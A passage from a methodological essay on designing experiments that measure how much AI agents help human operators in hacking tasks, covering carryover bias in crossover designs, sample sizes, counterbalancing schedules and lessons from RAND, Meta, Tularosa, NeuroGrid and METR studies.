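Using the same order for everyone makes the estimate worse. If everyone worked alone first, the success rate would rise from 30% alone to 65% with the agent, and augmentation would appear to be 35 percentage points. If everyone worked with the agent first, the success rate would be 50% with the agent and 65% alone, so the agent would appear to lower success by 15 points.

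Real operators would depart from these assumptions in both directions. Some would fail to reproduce a route that the agent found, while others who failed the first time would have learned enough to do better than a newcomer. Reusing the same target is a poor choice in either case. Shi and Ye explain that crossover trials mostly study outcomes that are not "absorbing", meaning that patients can return to their earlier state. Pain and asthma symptoms can return to their earlier level, but an operator who has learned a way into a server will still know it when attacking that server again.

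### Why balancing the orders is not enough

Psychologists call unequal carryover between two conditions asymmetrical transfer. In the 1960s, Poulton and Freeman argued that balancing the order of conditions does not remove it. Balancing does not change how much people learn from each condition. In the example, operators who start with the agent carry 16 points over to the next attempt and those who start alone carry over 6, regardless of how the laboratory divides them between the orders.

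Later writers found the problem in several fields. *Asymmetrical Transfer* (1983), a paper on drug experiments in which people serve as their own controls, warns that the order of treatments can largely determine the result. A drug's effect may look smaller or larger than it is, and earlier doses may change how people perform on the placebo. The paper suggests several causes, including practice, learned strategies and drug left in the body.

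Experimenters kept using within-subject designs. *"Pairwise Balanced" Latin Squares Should Always Be Used for Within-Subjects Designs* (Ostrom, Isaac and McCann, 1983) cites Poulton's count of experiments in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, where within-subject designs outnumbered between-subject ones by 1.7 to 1 in September 1972 and by 7.3 to 1 in September 1979. Ostrom and colleagues favoured better balancing, with each pair of conditions occurring equally often in either order. But they acknowledged that a standard analysis of such a design still tests each treatment combined with its own carryover, as the augmentation formula also shows for two conditions.

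The error can go in either direction. Ho and Min imagine an opioid that relieves back pain but causes severe withdrawal. Patients who take it first feel much worse on the placebo afterwards, while patients who take the placebo first carry over almost nothing. In Ho and Min's story, the regulator decides that the drug increases pain, but their own formula implies the opposite. The withdrawal pain occurs during the placebo period, so it counts against the placebo and makes the drug look better than it is. Similarly, an operator who comes to depend on the agent during a team attempt does worse alone afterwards, which inflates the estimate of augmentation.

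Another of their examples is closer to hacking. People solve problems in two sessions and receive an innovative prompt in one of them, which permanently changes how they approach such problems. Those who receive it first do better in the later session without it, so comparing the sessions understates the prompt's effect. The same would happen if operators copied the agent's method of checking a system.

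Only half of the difference in carryover enters the augmentation estimate. In the example, the crossover would make a helpful agent appear to lower success only if cT exceeded cS by more than 40 points, which is twice the true augmentation. *A Comparison of Four Methods for the Analysis of N-of-1 Trials* simulates trials in which individual patients alternate between treatments, and it shows a similar halving. With 20% carryover, two of the four methods produced estimates that were off by 10%.

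Recruiting more operators doesn't reduce this error. If the agent alone succeeded 50% of the time, true synergy would be zero, but the crossover would still estimate it at 5 points on average. A larger experiment would only make the laboratory more confident in this wrong estimate. Penn State's *15.2*, from the same statistics course, recommends preventing unequal carryover through the design instead of trying to correct for it in the analysis.

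### When small or equal carryover does little harm

Researchers who use crossovers usually defend them by arguing that carryover is often small or similar in both directions. *Carryover Effects (2 of 4)*, an online statistics lesson, gives a simple example of similar carryover. On their first attempt, people score 8 in one condition and 5 in the other. On their second, they score 10 and 7. Scores rise by 2 points in both conditions, so the difference between the conditions is 3 on both attempts.

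Shi and Ye found nearly the same pattern in real data from REACH, an HIV-prevention trial with 247 adolescent girls and young women. Each participant was assigned to use a monthly vaginal ring for six months and a daily pill for another six, in random order. The outcome was whether she used the product consistently.

| Order | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, then pill | Ring: 55.6% | Pill: 44.4% |
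| Pill, then ring | Pill: 48.0% | Ring: 52.8% |

Consistent use of the ring was 2.8 percentage points lower when people used it second, and consistent use of the pill was 3.6 points lower. Because the two declines were similar, the ring's advantage was 7.6 points in the first period and 8.4 in the second. The crossover average of 8.0 is only 0.4 points above the first-period figure. Shi and Ye concluded that any carryover was unlikely to change the result much. With about 120 people in each order, each of the four percentages has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points, so the close agreement could be partly luck.

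Equal carryover is plausible in a hacking experiment if operators already know the agent and its methods, and mainly learn about the test network and the scoring. Equal carryover is unlikely if novices learn new techniques from the agent, or if both attempts use the same target.

Even when carryover is equal, only the comparison between the two human conditions is unbiased. If cS and cT are both 6 and p is still 4, the crossover gives 35% for the human alone and 55% for the team, so it correctly estimates augmentation at 20 points. But it estimates synergy at 15 points when the true value is 10, the same error as before. The defence was developed for experiments in which the same people go through every condition, so it doesn't cover the agent-alone condition, which involves no people.

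The laboratory can estimate the team's lead over the agent accurately only if p + cS is close to zero. Keeping the error below 2 points requires p + cS to stay under 4. A warm-up would reduce p, and cS is probably smaller for experienced operators because a few more hours alone teach them little. Fatigue could also offset what operators learn, but it would be unwise to count on the two being equal.

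The same error matters more for synergy than for augmentation, because synergy is often smaller. An error of 5 points is an eighth of an augmentation of 40 points but half of a synergy of 10. Shi and Ye consider carryover in medicine usually small compared with the effect of treatment. No comparable evidence exists for hacking, where an agent may teach its human teammate.

Poulton had concluded that experimenters should ordinarily avoid within-subject designs, or back them up with separate groups. In *Within-Subjects Designs*, Greenwald (1976) tried to soften this advice by asking which level of practice the researcher cares about. He agreed that balancing the orders only partly helps when interference runs mostly in one direction, and that a researcher interested in unpractised people needs separate groups. But he rejected the idea that separate groups are always the standard of validity,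 because people who experience only one condition also respond to that situation, and it may differ from the one in which others will use the results.

He also pointed out that a treatment may work better or worse as people gain practice. Suppose practice adds 10 points to solo attempts but only 4 to team attempts, and nothing carries over from the agent. The crossover would give an augmentation of 17 points, the same as if p were 4 and cT were 6. In this case, though, 17 is a fair average of a 20-point gain for newcomers and a 14-point gain for practised operators. The two-order crossover can't distinguish this practice effect from carryover, because every second solo attempt follows a team attempt.

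Defining the benefit differently can also make the crossover's error larger. Shi and Ye define the second-period benefit as the difference in outcomes between people treated in both periods and people never treated. Suppose that on their second attempt, operators who worked alone both times would succeed 35% of the time, and operators who had the agent both times would succeed 62% of the time. Always having the agent would then add 20 percentage points on the first attempt and 27 on the second, an average of 23.5, but the crossover estimate would still be 15. Shi and Ye calculate that a crossover can have more statistical power than its first period alone despite a shortfall of this size, though detecting a benefit is easier than measuring how large it is.

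Greenwald's argument is strongest for a company whose hackers already move between solo jobs and jobs with the agent. The relevant success rates for that company are closer to the second-attempt rates of 50% alone and 60% in a team, which give an augmentation of 10 points and a synergy of 10 points. For a company whose hackers have never used the agent, the relevant rates are 30% alone and 50% in a team, so the crossover's rates of 40% and 55% don't describe either company's hackers.

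## Choosing between-subject, within-subject or mixed assignment

Between-subject assignment avoids carryover but needs more operators. Whether the extra recruitment is worthwhile depends on how many operators a crossover would save and how much carryover would bias its results.

### How many operators a crossover saves

The calculation requires s, the standard deviation of results on a single attempt, and r, the correlation between an operator's solo result and the same operator's team result. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, s is 0.46 when 30% of attempts succeed and 0.5 when half do, so 0.5 is a reasonable value for both human conditions.

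A between-subject trial with N operators puts N/2 in each condition. The average of each group has a variance of 2s²/N, and the variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of the two:

between-subject variance = 4s²/N

In a crossover, the laboratory first calculates the difference between each operator's two results. The variance of that difference is 2s²(1 − r), since any skill that helps an operator equally in both attempts cancels. Averaging over all N operators gives:

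crossover variance = 2s²(1 − r)/N

*Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) splits the variance of a result into one part that belongs to the person, whose share of the total is r, and another that changes from one measurement to the next. Under this model, a crossover is as precise as a between-subject design when it has (1 − r)/2 times as many operators. Using every operator in both conditions halves the number needed, and removing stable differences in skill multiplies it by a further 1 − r. Shi and Ye derive the same ratio for trials without carryover.

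To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation at the 5% significance level, a between-subject trial needs about 128 operators. A crossover needs about 32 if the correlation between operators' scores in the two conditions is r = 0.5, and only 64 even if r = 0.

Half a standard deviation is 25 percentage points here, which is a large effect. With r = 0.4, detecting an augmentation of 20 points requires about 196 operators in separate groups or 59 in a crossover. Detecting an augmentation of 10 points requires about 785 operators in separate groups or 235 in a crossover.

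A correlation of 0.4 is fairly high when each result is only a success or a failure. At the example's success rates of 30% alone and 50% with the agent, out of 100 operators, 24 would succeed both times, 26 only with the agent and 6 only alone, and 44 would fail both times. If skill made no difference, 15 would succeed both times. Even if everyone who succeeded alone also succeeded with the agent, the correlation would be only 0.65.

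A crossover saves proportionally fewer attempts than operators, because each operator makes two attempts. In the half-standard-deviation example, 32 operators make 64 attempts, compared with 128 attempts in separate groups. A crossover needs 1 − r times as many attempts as separate groups, so with r = 0.2 it would save only a fifth of them. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (2008) makes this comparison and favours the crossover whenever people differ at all, provided the experimenter is certain that there is no differential carryover. The number of attempts matters more to a laboratory that pays by the day and can recruit easily, while the number of operators matters more to one that has already approached every available expert.

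r has no effect on the comparison between the team and the agent, because the agent's runs aren't paired with any operator's results and skill differences between operators therefore don't cancel. A crossover still halves the number of operators needed, because every operator contributes a team attempt instead of only half of them.

### What shrinks the saving

Using two targets with different weaknesses limits the carryover of target knowledge, but it probably also lowers r, because someone who is good at attacking web applications may be mediocre at attacking servers.

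The published evidence on r is indirect. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments in which cybersecurity professionals spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. Stable differences between people accounted for 25.5% of the variance in how often they used each type of attack technique. If r for success were the same, a crossover would need 48 operators instead of 128, and a quarter fewer attempts. But technique counts from one exercise are weak evidence about success on two separate targets, so a laboratory still has to measure r.

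A crossover also saves fewer recruits when some operators don't complete both attempts. Kim and colleagues kept 33 participants and excluded 31 because their data were incomplete. *Comparing mixed oil to soybean oil lipid emulsion* reports a small crossover trial of intravenous nutrition at home that lost 9 of its 21 patients. Losing the same proportion of operators would raise the number of recruits needed from 32 to 56, still well below the 128 needed for separate groups. With r = 0.5, the crossover would need as many recruits as separate groups only if three-quarters of its operators failed to finish and nobody dropped out of the separate groups. Recruiting replacements doesn't remove the bias that arises if operators leave because they failed their first attempt.

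The second target needed for a within-subject trial also costs money. *Challenges and solutions in using virtual testbeds to study hacker cognitive constraints* lists creating enough varied material to prevent training effects as one of the difficulties of within-subject hacking studies. A between-subject trial can use a single target, but its result would then apply to only one kind of weakness.

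Neither design works well on a target that nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone solves. If 2% of operators succeed alone and 10% succeed with the agent, a crossover with 40 people would produce about one solo success and four team successes. Most operators would fail twice, so their results would not show who was more skilled. With these success rates, the correlation between operators' solo and team results (r) could not exceed 0.43. If the agent alone succeeds 95% of the time, synergy can be at most 5 percentage points.

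### When the saving outweighs the bias

A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased one if it varies less. Mean squared error combines the two problems by adding the square of the bias to the variance. For augmentation, the bias b is half the difference between the carryover from a solo attempt and the carryover from a team attempt, as the crossover formula showed. With the same number of operators in either design, the crossover has the smaller mean squared error if

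2s²(1 − r)/N + b² < 4s²/N

which is the same as

N < 2(1 + r)s²/b²

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the limit is 280 operators for a bias of 5 points and 70 for a bias of 10 points. Doubling the bias cuts the limit to a quarter. Researchers should therefore accept more carryover in small experiments than in large ones, because chance already makes the results of small experiments imprecise.

The formula also gives the largest bias a planned experiment can tolerate. For 40 operators, the limit is 13 points, a bias that would arise only if the two kinds of carryover differed by 26 points. The human uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and at that size the limit is 8 points.

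A confidence interval does not reveal this bias. Its width depends on how much the operators' results vary, and carryover can shift all the results in one condition without making them vary more. At the break-even number of operators, with r = 0.4, a 95% interval from the crossover would contain the true augmentation only about 67% of the time. This percentage is the same for any size of bias, because a smaller bias raises the break-even number and so narrows the interval. Keeping the percentage above 90% would limit the experiment to about 50 operators for a bias of 5 points, or about 13 for a bias of 10.

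Even when a crossover is the better choice, readers can place too much confidence in its result, so they need a separate statement of how much carryover is plausible. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) reports that many papers in that field don't acknowledge the threat of carryover.

The calculation changes if the laboratory only wants to know whether the agent helps. Shi and Ye show that when carryover makes a treatment look less effective, a one-sided test loses some power to detect a real benefit but doesn't produce extra false positives. With r = 0.4, the crossover remains more powerful than separate groups until carryover hides about 45% of the true augmentation (9 of 20 points). This limit doesn't depend on the number of operators.

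That reassurance doesn't apply to synergy, because a crossover can overstate it. The break-even number is also lower for the comparison between team and agent, at s²/b². With a bias of 5 points, it is 100 operators instead of 280.

The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for the laboratory's 40 operators, in percentage points. The figures are for s = 0.5, r = 0.4 and enough agent runs to measure the agent's own success rate almost exactly.

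| Assignment | Team minus human | Team minus agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 alone, 20 with the agent | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Crossover without bias | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Crossover with 5 points of bias | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| All 40 with the agent, one attempt each | No estimate | 7.9 |

The design in the last row gives every operator a single team attempt. It suits cases where the agent is clearly better than operators working alone, because synergy is then the team's success rate minus the agent's. It matches the precision of an unbiased crossover and removes carryover. However, the laboratory cannot estimate augmentation, and it needs outside evidence, or a small group of operators working alone, to establish that the agent is better. A small group is enough when operators succeed 10% of the time and the agent 80%, but it would not settle the question at the example's 30% and 40%.

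### Separate groups in the RAND trial

RAND studied attackers below expert level in a between-subject trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues set challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These formed three attack chains, each a sequence of questions leading to a complete operation. The AI group used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

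In the trial, novices gained 18 points with AI on the easiest chain and technical participants gained 5, but almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The results were generally not statistically significant, but AI may still have made a difference. With s = 0.5, a comparison using all 157 people has a standard error of 8 points and would reliably detect only effects of about 22 points or more. Each skill group had fewer people, so a comparison within one could reliably detect only larger effects.

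With r = 0.4, a crossover with the same people would have had a standard error of 4.4 points. It would have helped little with the harder chains, where most second attempts would also have failed. Sperisen and colleagues later found that an agent could solve all of these challenges, so repeating the experiment with that agent could not show positive synergy.

RAND's online summary doesn't explain why the study used separate groups, but the results suggest a good reason. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. Both could last into a later solo attempt, and that would have shrunk the uplift measured in a crossover. A second attempt would also have required another set of chains and, because participants had eight hours for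 the harder challenges, another full day.

Some of the trial's other results need careful interpretation despite random assignment. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. Because these figures include only people who finished, they could understate the true gain in speed if AI helped weaker participants to finish, which would make finishers with and without AI no longer comparable. The models also refused requests from half of the AI group, so the trial measured the benefit of AI with its safeguards in place.

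### Mixed assignment in the Tularosa study

A mixed design compares separate groups on a first attempt, then has the same people make a second attempt under changed conditions. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) used this design to test defensive deception on 132 professional red teamers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Each spent two days working alone against a simulated company network of 50 machines. Some networks also contained 50 decoys, which looked like real machines over the network but ran no real services. Some participants were told that the network might contain deception.

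| Group | Day one | Day two |
|---|---|---|
| A | No decoys, no warning | Decoys, no warning |
| B | No decoys, warning | No decoys, no warning |
| C | Decoys, no warning | No decoys, no warning |
| D | Decoys, warning | No decoys, no warning |

On day one, the four groups form a between-subject experiment. Across the two days, groups A and C form a two-order crossover, since one gained decoys and the other lost them. Groups B, C and D had different first days but the same condition on day two, so any difference between their day-two results beyond chance must come from their earlier experience. Researchers can therefore observe carryover directly, which a two-order crossover alone doesn't allow.

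Ferguson-Walter and colleagues included the within-subject part to reduce the effect of differences between individuals. They gave everyone a new variation of the network on the second day, prohibited discussion of the task during breaks, and required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. They did not keep any group in the same condition for both days. Such a group would have let them measure the effect of practice separately.

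*An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) shows the consequences. Frustration rose on the second day in the group that gained decoys and fell in the other three. Ferguson-Walter attributes the fall to both learning and the absence of decoys, but the design can't separate their effects. Some people didn't return for the second day. One professional hacker, whom the researchers had warned about deception on day one, kept looking for it throughout day two, when there were no warnings or decoys. This is a clear case of carryover, although of suspicion rather than skill.

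Ferguson-Walter used only the first day's data for most of the main results, which was possible because the study had enough people for a between-subject comparison before anyone changed condition. A crossover of 32 operators, planned for an effect of half a standard deviation, would have less than a 30% chance of detecting that effect from first attempts alone. Analyzing first attempts alone is therefore a useful fallback only if the laboratory recruits enough people for a between-subject comparison.

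An experiment with AI agents could improve on the Tularosa design by using four orders: solo then team, team then solo, solo twice and team twice. If 35% of operators succeeded alone after a first solo attempt and 50% succeeded alone after a team attempt, the 15-point difference would be the carryover effect of working with the agent first instead of alone. Detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 170 operators in each of the solo-solo and team-solo orders. Splitting 40 operators four ways would leave only ten per order, which would weaken the main comparison without measuring carryover usefully.

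### Self-selected groups in NeuroGrid

A large sample doesn't remove selection bias when participants choose their own condition. NeuroGrid was a 72-hour competition run by the training company Hack The Box, with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Teams registered as either human-only teams or AI-agent teams, in which agents worked under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, about 73% of the 120 AI-agent teams solved one or more, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams.

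Chance alone can't plausibly explain a gap of 27 points between groups of this size, but differences between the teams could. For example, strong teams might solve at least one challenge 90% of the time and weak teams 30% of the time, with or without AI. If 72% of the AI-agent teams and 27% of the human-only teams were strong, this would produce exactly the observed results. Those proportions are hypothetical, but people who already know how to connect an agent to hacking tools may well be better prepared than the average entrant.

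The comparison also leaves out teams that registered but never started. Of the registered teams, 1,337 were human-only and 156 had AI agents. Counting the teams that never started as failures lowers the success rates to about 33% for human-only teams and 56% for teams with AI agents, and narrows the gap to 23 points.

Help Net Security reports that AI-agent teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times in the top 5%. This comparison by skill is harder to interpret because a team's rank already includes whatever help the AI gave it, so teams at the same rank may have very different skills. If the top 5% was taken separately within each group, it also contained only six AI-agent teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) describes the same competition as showing a benefit for experienced teams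 and a weaker result for beginners. The two accounts may differ because Help Net Security emphasises the number of challenges solved, while IT Brief gives more weight to speed, which favoured AI mainly among the best teams.

In NeuroGrid, which Help Net Security calls possibly the largest controlled dataset of its kind, 1,078 teams faced the same challenges under the same time limit, but nobody controlled which teams used AI. RAND's 157 randomly assigned participants are therefore better evidence about the effect of AI access. NeuroGrid is still useful for planning, because it indicates which difficulty levels would keep participants from all failing or all succeeding.

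### A procedure for choosing

A laboratory can settle most of the decision before recruiting anyone, by working through these steps in order:

1. Decide which comparison matters. If the only question is whether humans add anything to a clearly stronger agent, give each operator one team attempt. If the laboratory also wants to know what the agent adds to humans, it needs both human conditions.
2. Check whether there are two suitable targets. With a single target, or two that share a weakness, use separate groups.
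3. Calculate the precision of separate groups with the operators available. If 4s²/N is small enough, use them, since the result will need no argument about carryover.
4. If it is too large, calculate the largest tolerable bias, which is s√(2(1 + r)/N) for augmentation and s/√N for the team's lead over the agent. Use a crossover if carryover and practice are likely to stay within both limits.
5. If they aren't, recruit more people or accept a less precise answer from separate groups. Consider repeating conditions in some orders only if the experiment can afford hundreds of operators.

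The case for a crossover is stronger when operators are experienced and already use the agent, when their skill varies widely, or when few people can be recruited. The case for separate groups is stronger when operators are novices, because they are likely to learn more from a first attempt. It is also stronger when operators will find the team condition hard to forget, such as when the agent explains each step, or when the task takes several days and people are unlikely to return.

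A pilot should first measure how often operators succeed alone and with the agent, and how often the agent succeeds by itself. If any of these rates is close to 0% or 100%, the laboratory should change the targets before choosing an assignment. The pilot should also record how many operators return for a second attempt, and whether they are still improving after the warm-up.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of r, the correlation between the same operators' scores in two conditions. If 20 operators produce a correlation of 0.4, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The cautious approach is to plan for r = 0, which still requires only half as many operators as a design with separate groups, and treat any positive correlation as extra precision.

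A pilot of ordinary size is too small to measure the carryover bias. With 20 operators, the standard error of b would be about 19 points, larger than most biases that would matter. At this stage, the laboratory can learn more by checking the logs for whether operators working alone reuse the agent's commands, follow its order of checks, or give up sooner than people who have never used it. If several operators do, the laboratory should assume a large bias even if the pilot's success rates look balanced.

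With the example's 40 operators, separate groups would estimate an augmentation of 20 points with a typical error of almost 16, which is too imprecise to be much use. With the expected bias of 5 points, the crossover reduces that error to 10. This bias is also below the crossover's limits of 13 points for augmentation and 8 for the team's lead over the agent. The laboratory should therefore choose the crossover, although its typical error of over 9 points for synergy would still be too large to establish that a synergy of 10 points is real.

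## Ordering and counterbalancing the attempts

Having chosen a crossover, the laboratory has to decide which operators work alone first and which target each one attacks in each attempt. Counterbalancing means arranging these so that each condition occurs equally often in each position in the order and on each target. An experiment at Meta shows the drawback of balancing only the targets.

### What a fixed order leaves unexplained

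In 2024, Meta tested whether Llama 3 405B, then its largest language model, made people better at hacking. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which 62 employees completed. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking one machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one using a search engine and the model. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the network to taking full control.

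The model ran in a chat window with no connection to the hacking tools, so participants had to copy text between the two. Current agents run the tools themselves, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, while experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

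Wan and colleagues randomly assigned half of each skill group to start with one machine and half with the other, so a difference in difficulty between the machines is unlikely to explain much of the result. But everyone worked without the model first, so the comparison combines the effect of the model with everything else that changed between the first hour and the second.

For novices, those other changes could account for the whole gain. The 31 novices could have completed 124 phases in each hour, so seven extra phases is an improvement of 5.6 percentage points. If practice and carryover from the solo hour added that much, the model contributed nothing. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned techniques in the first hour, and that the break lasted only five to ten minutes, so participants didn't have to warm up again.

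Other influences would have lowered scores in the second hour. People may have been tired, and those whose sessions overran may have hurried to get to their next meeting. The experts' small decline could mean that the model hindered them, or that it helped them slightly but fatigue lowered their scores by more.

Because everyone worked without the model first, disruptions also affected the two conditions unequally. The model went offline between the two hours of one session, so seven experts had to do their second hour, the one with the model, on a later day. Of the 85 people scheduled to take part, 23 did not complete both hours. Wan and colleagues don't report how many of them never arrived and how many left partway through, but anyone who left between the two hours had worked only without the model.

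Reversing the order for half of the participants would have required no extra people or machines. It would also have introduced carryover from the model. 22 of the 31 novices said they learned faster with its help, and they might have used what they learned when they later worked alone for an hour. Even so, practice and fatigue effects common to both orders would have cancelled out.

### Four groups for 40 operators and two targets

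The smallest fully balanced schedule crosses the order of conditions with the order of targets. The laboratory's targets are X (the web application) and Y (the server), and each group has ten operators.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone on X | Team on Y |
| 2 | Alone on Y | Team on X |
| 3 | Team on X | Alone on Y |
| 4 | Team on Y | Alone on X |

Each condition occurs 20 times in each position and 20 times on each target. Each target comes first for 20 operators and second for the other 20.

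Two groups of 20 would be simpler to run, but any two of these groups leave something unbalanced. Suppose the server (Y) is 10 points easier than the web application (X) in both conditions. Operators alone then succeed on 25% of first attempts at X and 35% at Y, and teams succeed on 45% and 55%, so true augmentation is 20 points. Suppose also that practice adds 4 points to every second attempt and that there is no carryover.

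| Groups used | What always occurs together | Estimated augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Working alone and going first | 24 |
| 1 and 4 | Working alone and target X | 30 |
| 1 and 3 | Target X and going first | 20 |
| All four | Nothing | 20 |

Using only groups 1 and 2 reproduces Meta's schedule, which adds the practice effect to the estimate of augmentation. Using only groups 1 and 4 balances the order of the conditions, but operators always have the agent on the easier target, so the estimate includes the difference in difficulty. Using only groups 1 and 3 gives the correct estimate, but second attempts succeed 14 points more often than first ones, and the laboratory can't tell whether the operators improved or Y was easier. With all four groups, it can estimate the 4 points of practice and the 10 points of difficulty separately.

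The next table lists what the four-group schedule does to other sources of error in the augmentation estimate.

| Source of error | Does the schedule remove it? |
|---|---|
| Practice or fatigue that is the same in both orders | Yes |
| One target being easier in both conditions | Yes |
| Stable differences in operators' skill | Yes, because everyone works in both conditions |
| The agent helping more on one target | No, but both targets count equally in the average |
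| Different carryover in the two orders | No, half of the difference remains |
| An update to the agent during the study | Only if all four groups run over the same period |

The team's lead over the agent still includes the effects of practice and carryover. Experimenters should also split the agent's solo runs equally between targets X and Y, because otherwise a difference between the targets would look like a difference between the agent and the team.

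Running the groups one after another would undo some of the balance. If groups 1 and 2 came in the first week and groups 3 and 4 in the second, an update to the agent between the two weeks would affect the orders differently. Changes in how staff run the sessions could do the same. Wan and colleagues report that their supervisors became more efficient at running sessions, and that some early sessions ran over time. Each day should therefore include operators from all four groups.

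The schedule protects the overall averages much better than it protects the results for individual groups. A success rate based on ten people has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a surprising result in one group is weak evidence.

### Schedules with more than two attempts

Giving each operator more attempts increases precision, but every extra attempt requires another target with a different weakness and several more hours of work. With four targets, half of the operators could alternate solo, team, solo, team, and the other half the reverse, so that the effects of practice cancel out between the two halves.

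A better option for the same number of attempts is solo, team, team, solo for half of the operators and team, solo, solo, team for the rest. Each operator's solo and team attempts have the same average position in the sequence, so if operators improve by the same amount each time, practice helps both conditions equally for every individual. Improvement is usually fastest at the start, so the laboratory still needs both orders. This schedule also includes consecutive attempts in the same condition, which the laboratory can use to check whether operators direct the agent better when they have just done it.

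Some laboratories will want to compare several forms of human-agent work. Suppose there are four conditions:

- A: the operator works alone;
- B: the agent only gives advice;
- C: the agent carries out steps that the operator approves;
- D: the agent runs the attack, and the operator can interrupt.

Four conditions can be ordered in 24 ways, too many for 40 operators. A Latin square needs only four orders, which form the rows of a grid where every condition appears once in each row and column. Each condition therefore comes first, second, third and last equally often. The simplest version moves every condition along by one place in each row. A Williams design is a Latin square in which each condition also comes immediately after every other condition equally often.

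| Group | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, A | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | D, A, C, B |

In the simple square, the advice condition comes straight after solo work in three groups and first in the other, so it never follows either condition in which the agent acts. If operators do well with advice, it may be because they have just practised alone. In the Williams design, advice follows each of the other three conditions once. Every pair of conditions also occurs equally often in either order, the balance that Ostrom and colleagues recommended.

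An odd number of conditions needs two Latin squares, so three conditions require six orders. The targets need balancing as well. Crossing four orders of conditions with four orders of targets produces 16 groups. Because 40 operators don't divide evenly into 16 groups, the laboratory would have to recruit 32 or 48.

Longer schedules correct for carryover less than their complexity suggests. In the earlier example, a team attempt adds 10 points more to the next attempt than a solo attempt does. The table shows the resulting error, in percentage points, in the estimated difference between two conditions, assuming that an attempt's carryover is the same whatever condition comes next.

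| Schedule | Carryover affects only the next attempt | Carryover lasts and adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Solo, team, and the reverse | 5 | 5 |
| Solo, team, solo, team, and the reverse | 7.5 | 5 |
| Solo, team, team, solo, and the reverse | 2.5 | 5 |
| Williams design with four conditions | 2.5 | 5 |

If carryover fades after one attempt, alternating is the worst schedule, because every attempt after the first follows the opposite condition. Repeating a condition or using a Williams design reduces the error to a quarter of the difference in carryover. But an operator who has learned a technique from the agent will probably remember it all day. Then all four schedules give an estimate that is off by 5 points, and extra attempts improve only its precision.

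### Assigning the agent task by task

The laboratory could decide at random before each attempt whether the operator gets the agent, instead of following a fixed schedule. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used this method to study software developers.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list real tasks from projects they already worked on. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Fixing the list first kept developers from choosing easier tasks after learning which condition they were in.

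The developers completed 246 tasks, and the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had shortened it by 20%. The result applies to AI tools from early 2025 and to people who knew their projects very well.

The coin flips didn't control the order of the work, because developers usually received several assignments at once and could do them in any order. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh and the tasks with AI when they were tired, working with AI would have looked slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues couldn't rule it out. A hacking laboratory can avoid the problem by revealing one target and one condition at a time.

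Random assignment can also deal with differential carryover, which the fixed schedules can't. With a separate coin flip for each attempt, team and solo attempts are each equally likely to follow either kind of attempt. Both conditions therefore receive the same carryover on average, and the difference between them is unbiased if carryover adds the same amount to either. The team's lead over the agent will still be overestimated if operators improve with practice.

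This benefit depends on comparing all team attempts with all solo attempts, which gives up much of the precision gained by comparing operators with themselves. If the analysis compares only attempts by the same operator, lasting carryover again produces an error of 5 points in the example. Coin flips would also leave about one of the 40 operators with the same condition for all six targets. Giving everyone exactly three attempts in each condition prevents this, but it also brings back the 5-point error if carryover lasts.

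METR's second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

More developers had become unwilling to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have contributed.

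Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long either task had taken. The same could happen in a hacking experiment if operators attacked one target while an agent ran on another. The laboratory should give operators access to one target at a time and measure success within a fixed period.

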